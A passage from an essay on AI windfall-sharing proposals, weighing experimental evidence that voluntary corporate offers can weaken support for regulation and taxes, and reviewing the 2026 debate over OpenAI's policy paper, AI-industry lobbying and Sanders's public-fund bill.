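A law could overcome most of these obstacles, as Sanders's 50% plan tries to do, although O'Keefe and colleagues expect that American courts might make the government pay compensation. A private contract could do so only if the companies agreed, so schemes that companies accept voluntarily will tend to share income but not control, as the Clause does.

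Defenders can reply that governments have other ways to control AI, and that the Clause might make these easier to use. American law doesn't forbid a monopoly unless the company gained or kept it by anti-competitive conduct, so a government might need new rules for a dominant AI firm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Clause would leave the firm and its shareholders with less money to resist such rules, and that groups funded by the windfall could lobby for them. They also suggest, less reassuringly, that regulation might be less necessary because the public would already share in the monopoly's profits.

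People who received windfall payments would have a reason to oppose rules that reduced the firm's profits. If a new rule took 10% off the profits of the firm earning $2.56 trillion, the recipients would lose proportionally more than the shareholders. The firm's payment under the illustrative formula would fall by 19%, from $268 billion to $216 billion, because all the lost profit would come from the 20% bracket.

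A tax on profits also gives a government an interest in a company's success. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which opposes Altman's offer, points out that governments don't always put this interest first. Britain promoted electric cars even though it raises a lot of money from taxes on fossil fuels, and governments tax cigarettes while strictly controlling their sale. However, those industries do visible damage, and governments took decades to restrain tobacco companies.

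### Whether small measures weaken support for large ones

Experiments on environmental policy offer the clearest evidence that voluntary action can displace government action. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested three groups that often call for strict rules: voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported measures such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again.

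The researchers varied how much the companies would do and how many would take part. In the packaging example, either half or all of the companies would promise containers with 30% or 70% recycled content. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most of all when the whole industry joined.

In a summary of the research for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of political contests over regulation. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when no company acted voluntarily, 16% when every company made a weak promise, and 4% when every company made a demanding one. A demanding promise had little effect when only half of the companies made it.

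These results suggest that the Windfall Clause has displaced very little so far, since no AI company has signed it. A grant programme at one company would probably not displace much either. By Malhotra's estimates, an industry-wide offer is most likely to undermine support for something stronger, such as Sanders's 50% plan. Altman's idea that every leading American AI company should give the public 5% of its shares would be a modest offer of this kind.

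Six other experiments, published in 2019, tested whether a small government measure reduces support for a tax. In most of them, the tax was $40 per ton of carbon emissions. The small measure was a "nudge", a policy that influences people's choices without forcing or charging them. It automatically signed households up for green electricity and let them opt out. Some experiments also used two pension policies, higher social security contributions and automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan.

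Some participants could only approve or reject the tax, while others could also choose the nudge. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but in different orders. The table shows how many people supported the tax.

| Participants and policy | Tax alone or considered first | With the nudge available or considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
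| 800 online participants, carbon tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Same 800, carbon tax with its costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 802 online participants, carbon tax with green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Same 802, carbon tax with unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 online participants, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| Same 1,208, pension contributions | 59% | 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
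| Same 641, pension contributions | 64% | 54% |
| 757 participants, carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons in which the nudge addressed the same problem. Four of the drops were not statistically significant, but the overall pattern is clear. Support did not fall when the nudge concerned pensions instead of energy, so people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Expertise did little to prevent the drop in support for the tax, since more than half of the policy graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

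In the last experiment, the researchers prevented the effect by telling participants that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions. Support for the tax was then 72%, as high as when people considered the tax first, and most participants still supported the nudge. Support for the tax also recovered when people learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes.

The Windfall Clause resembles these nudges because it costs almost nothing now and can look like a solution. If the results carry over, its supporters could reduce the danger of displacing redistribution by saying how little the clause would raise in most circumstances. Half a percent of Nvidia's profit, for example, sounds smaller than a promise to "share the windfall".

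None of these experiments tested a company's promise to share future profits. Participants made imaginary decisions in a short survey, whereas real legislation takes months of argument. Some may also have welcomed an excuse to avoid a carbon tax because it would raise their own bills. Most voters would not expect to pay a tax on AI companies, so a voluntary alternative might tempt them less.

Research on attitudes to the rich is more relevant. *Why People Oppose Taxing the Rich* examines how describing rich people as hard-working, greedy or generous affects support for progressive taxes. Its subtitle, "It Depends on Their Kindness", suggests that people are less willing to tax rich people they see as kind. If so, a founder's public pledge could make voters less willing to tax founders. *Billionaire Superstar*, a survey experiment with 9,013 Americans, found that information about billionaires'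 merit, spending, wealth and taxes strongly changed what people believed about them. It did not test the effect of information about their donations.

Voluntary action may sometimes be better than the law it prevents. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) notes that self-regulation can save the costs of making and enforcing rules, if companies actually change what they do. Voluntary action could also help bring about a law by showing that a demanding standard is affordable, which would give other companies fewer excuses to resist.

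### When companies donate for political reasons

Corporate giving can also influence politicians directly. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that a charitable foundation linked to a large American company gave more to charities in a congressional district after the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. Companies' openly political donations followed a similar pattern.

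From several such comparisons, Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have a political motive. That amounts to 2.5 times what companies donate each year through political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns, and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. Companies must disclose political donations and lobbying, but voters can't easily see influence through charitable giving, and the public helps pay for it through the tax deduction.

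The estimate also implies that about 94% of corporate giving doesn't have this motive, and no comparable study exists of AI companies' foundations. But the estimate supports one part of the critics' case, that a company can gain political influence through charity without an explicit deal. A fund with an independent distributor would reduce this danger, because the company couldn't direct grants to the districts of useful politicians.

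### What AI companies offered and opposed in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, new taxes and shorter working weeks. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that OpenAI could point to ambitious reforms while governments did nothing. He argued that such reforms would require difficult political work and wouldn't happen just because a company had described them. He would have been more impressed if the industry had redirected its political money and lobbying towards these reforms.

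Much of that money goes through Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Its backers launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been its biggest donor, Goldman reports, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, whose team wrote the April paper, is considered a force behind the lobbying. The committee's initial commitments would have covered a thousand of the $100,000 research grants that OpenAI offered alongside the paper.

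The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the state's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Goldman that Bores had promoted the same policies OpenAI was now endorsing. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while California debated a similar law, SB 53. OpenAI had implied that Musk secretly funded Encode. Although Calvin is a party to the dispute, he praised the April paper as a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits, incident reports and government restrictions on certain uses of AI.

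OpenAI presented the paper as a starting point for democratic debate. Both the paper and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also suggested taxes that would fall on AI companies or their investors, which gives the companies some defence against the charge of displacing taxes. A company that wanted only to avoid taxation would be unlikely to publish a list of taxes it might pay, though it might if it thought Congress was unlikely to adopt them.

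Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank and a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, said in Goldman's article that OpenAI had the biggest stake in the outcome and that its proposals would leave it largely free to act within limits it had done much to set. She thought this was a reason to involve other people in the debate rather than dismiss the paper, and she agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind.

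The fight over Bores shows that a company can offer the public a share of the money while its leaders pay to defeat politicians who want more control over the technology. The Windfall Clause similarly separates sharing AI's benefits from controlling it, but leaves the question of control open, whereas Leading the Future's donors oppose giving politicians more control. Because the fight concerned safety rules rather than redistribution, it doesn't show that the industry used promises of shared wealth to defeat a tax.

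### Whether the offers widened the debate

Proposals from rich people might also make it easier to demand a larger public share of AI gains. After Altman said that every American should own part of the country's companies, opponents found it harder to dismiss the idea as socialist, and the debate could turn to how large the share should be. Sanders's bill cited Anthropic's interest in national wealth funds as evidence of industry support. Zuckerman was not surprised that Sanders wanted to redistribute AI wealth but was struck by President Trump's apparent enthusiasm for the same idea.

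In June 2026, two months after OpenAI's paper, about seven in ten Americans in a survey supported transferring half of large AI companies' stock to a public fund. The companies' offers had not eliminated demand for something much bigger. But nobody had asked the same question before April, so the survey can't show whether or how the paper affected support.

The proposals may also deserve less credit than this account gives them. Sanders bases his case on humanity's contribution to AI, not on anything Altman had written, and Alaska's dividend is decades older than either man's plan. Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that people had already said "all of it" at nine Senate sessions on AI. She said the sessions had lacked real mechanisms to achieve the goals.

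The order of events in 2026 supports another explanation, that demand for redistribution produced Altman's 5% plan. Sanders introduced his bill in June, and the press reported the plan in July. The talks behind the plan may have begun earlier, but the sequence fits Egorov and Harstad's model, in which a firm makes a voluntary offer because it fears a stricter public rule. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* interprets the plan as an attempt to ward off a backlash, and Zuckerman also warns that a fund might protect AI companies against regulation and competition. If this explanation is right, the companies would have less reason to honour the offer once the demand had faded.

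The clearest evidence of displacement would be a legislature dropping a tax because companies had promised to share their gains. Congress was not close to passing such a tax in 2026, with or without the companies' proposals, so there was little to displace. A better test will come if a bill gains a real chance of passing and the companies respond with a joint offer.

A company that signs the Windfall Clause could show its sincerity now by promising not to lobby against taxes on AI profits, directly or through political committees, and by agreeing that any such tax would count towards its donation. The promise would be expensive only for a company that hoped to use the Clause to keep its taxes low.
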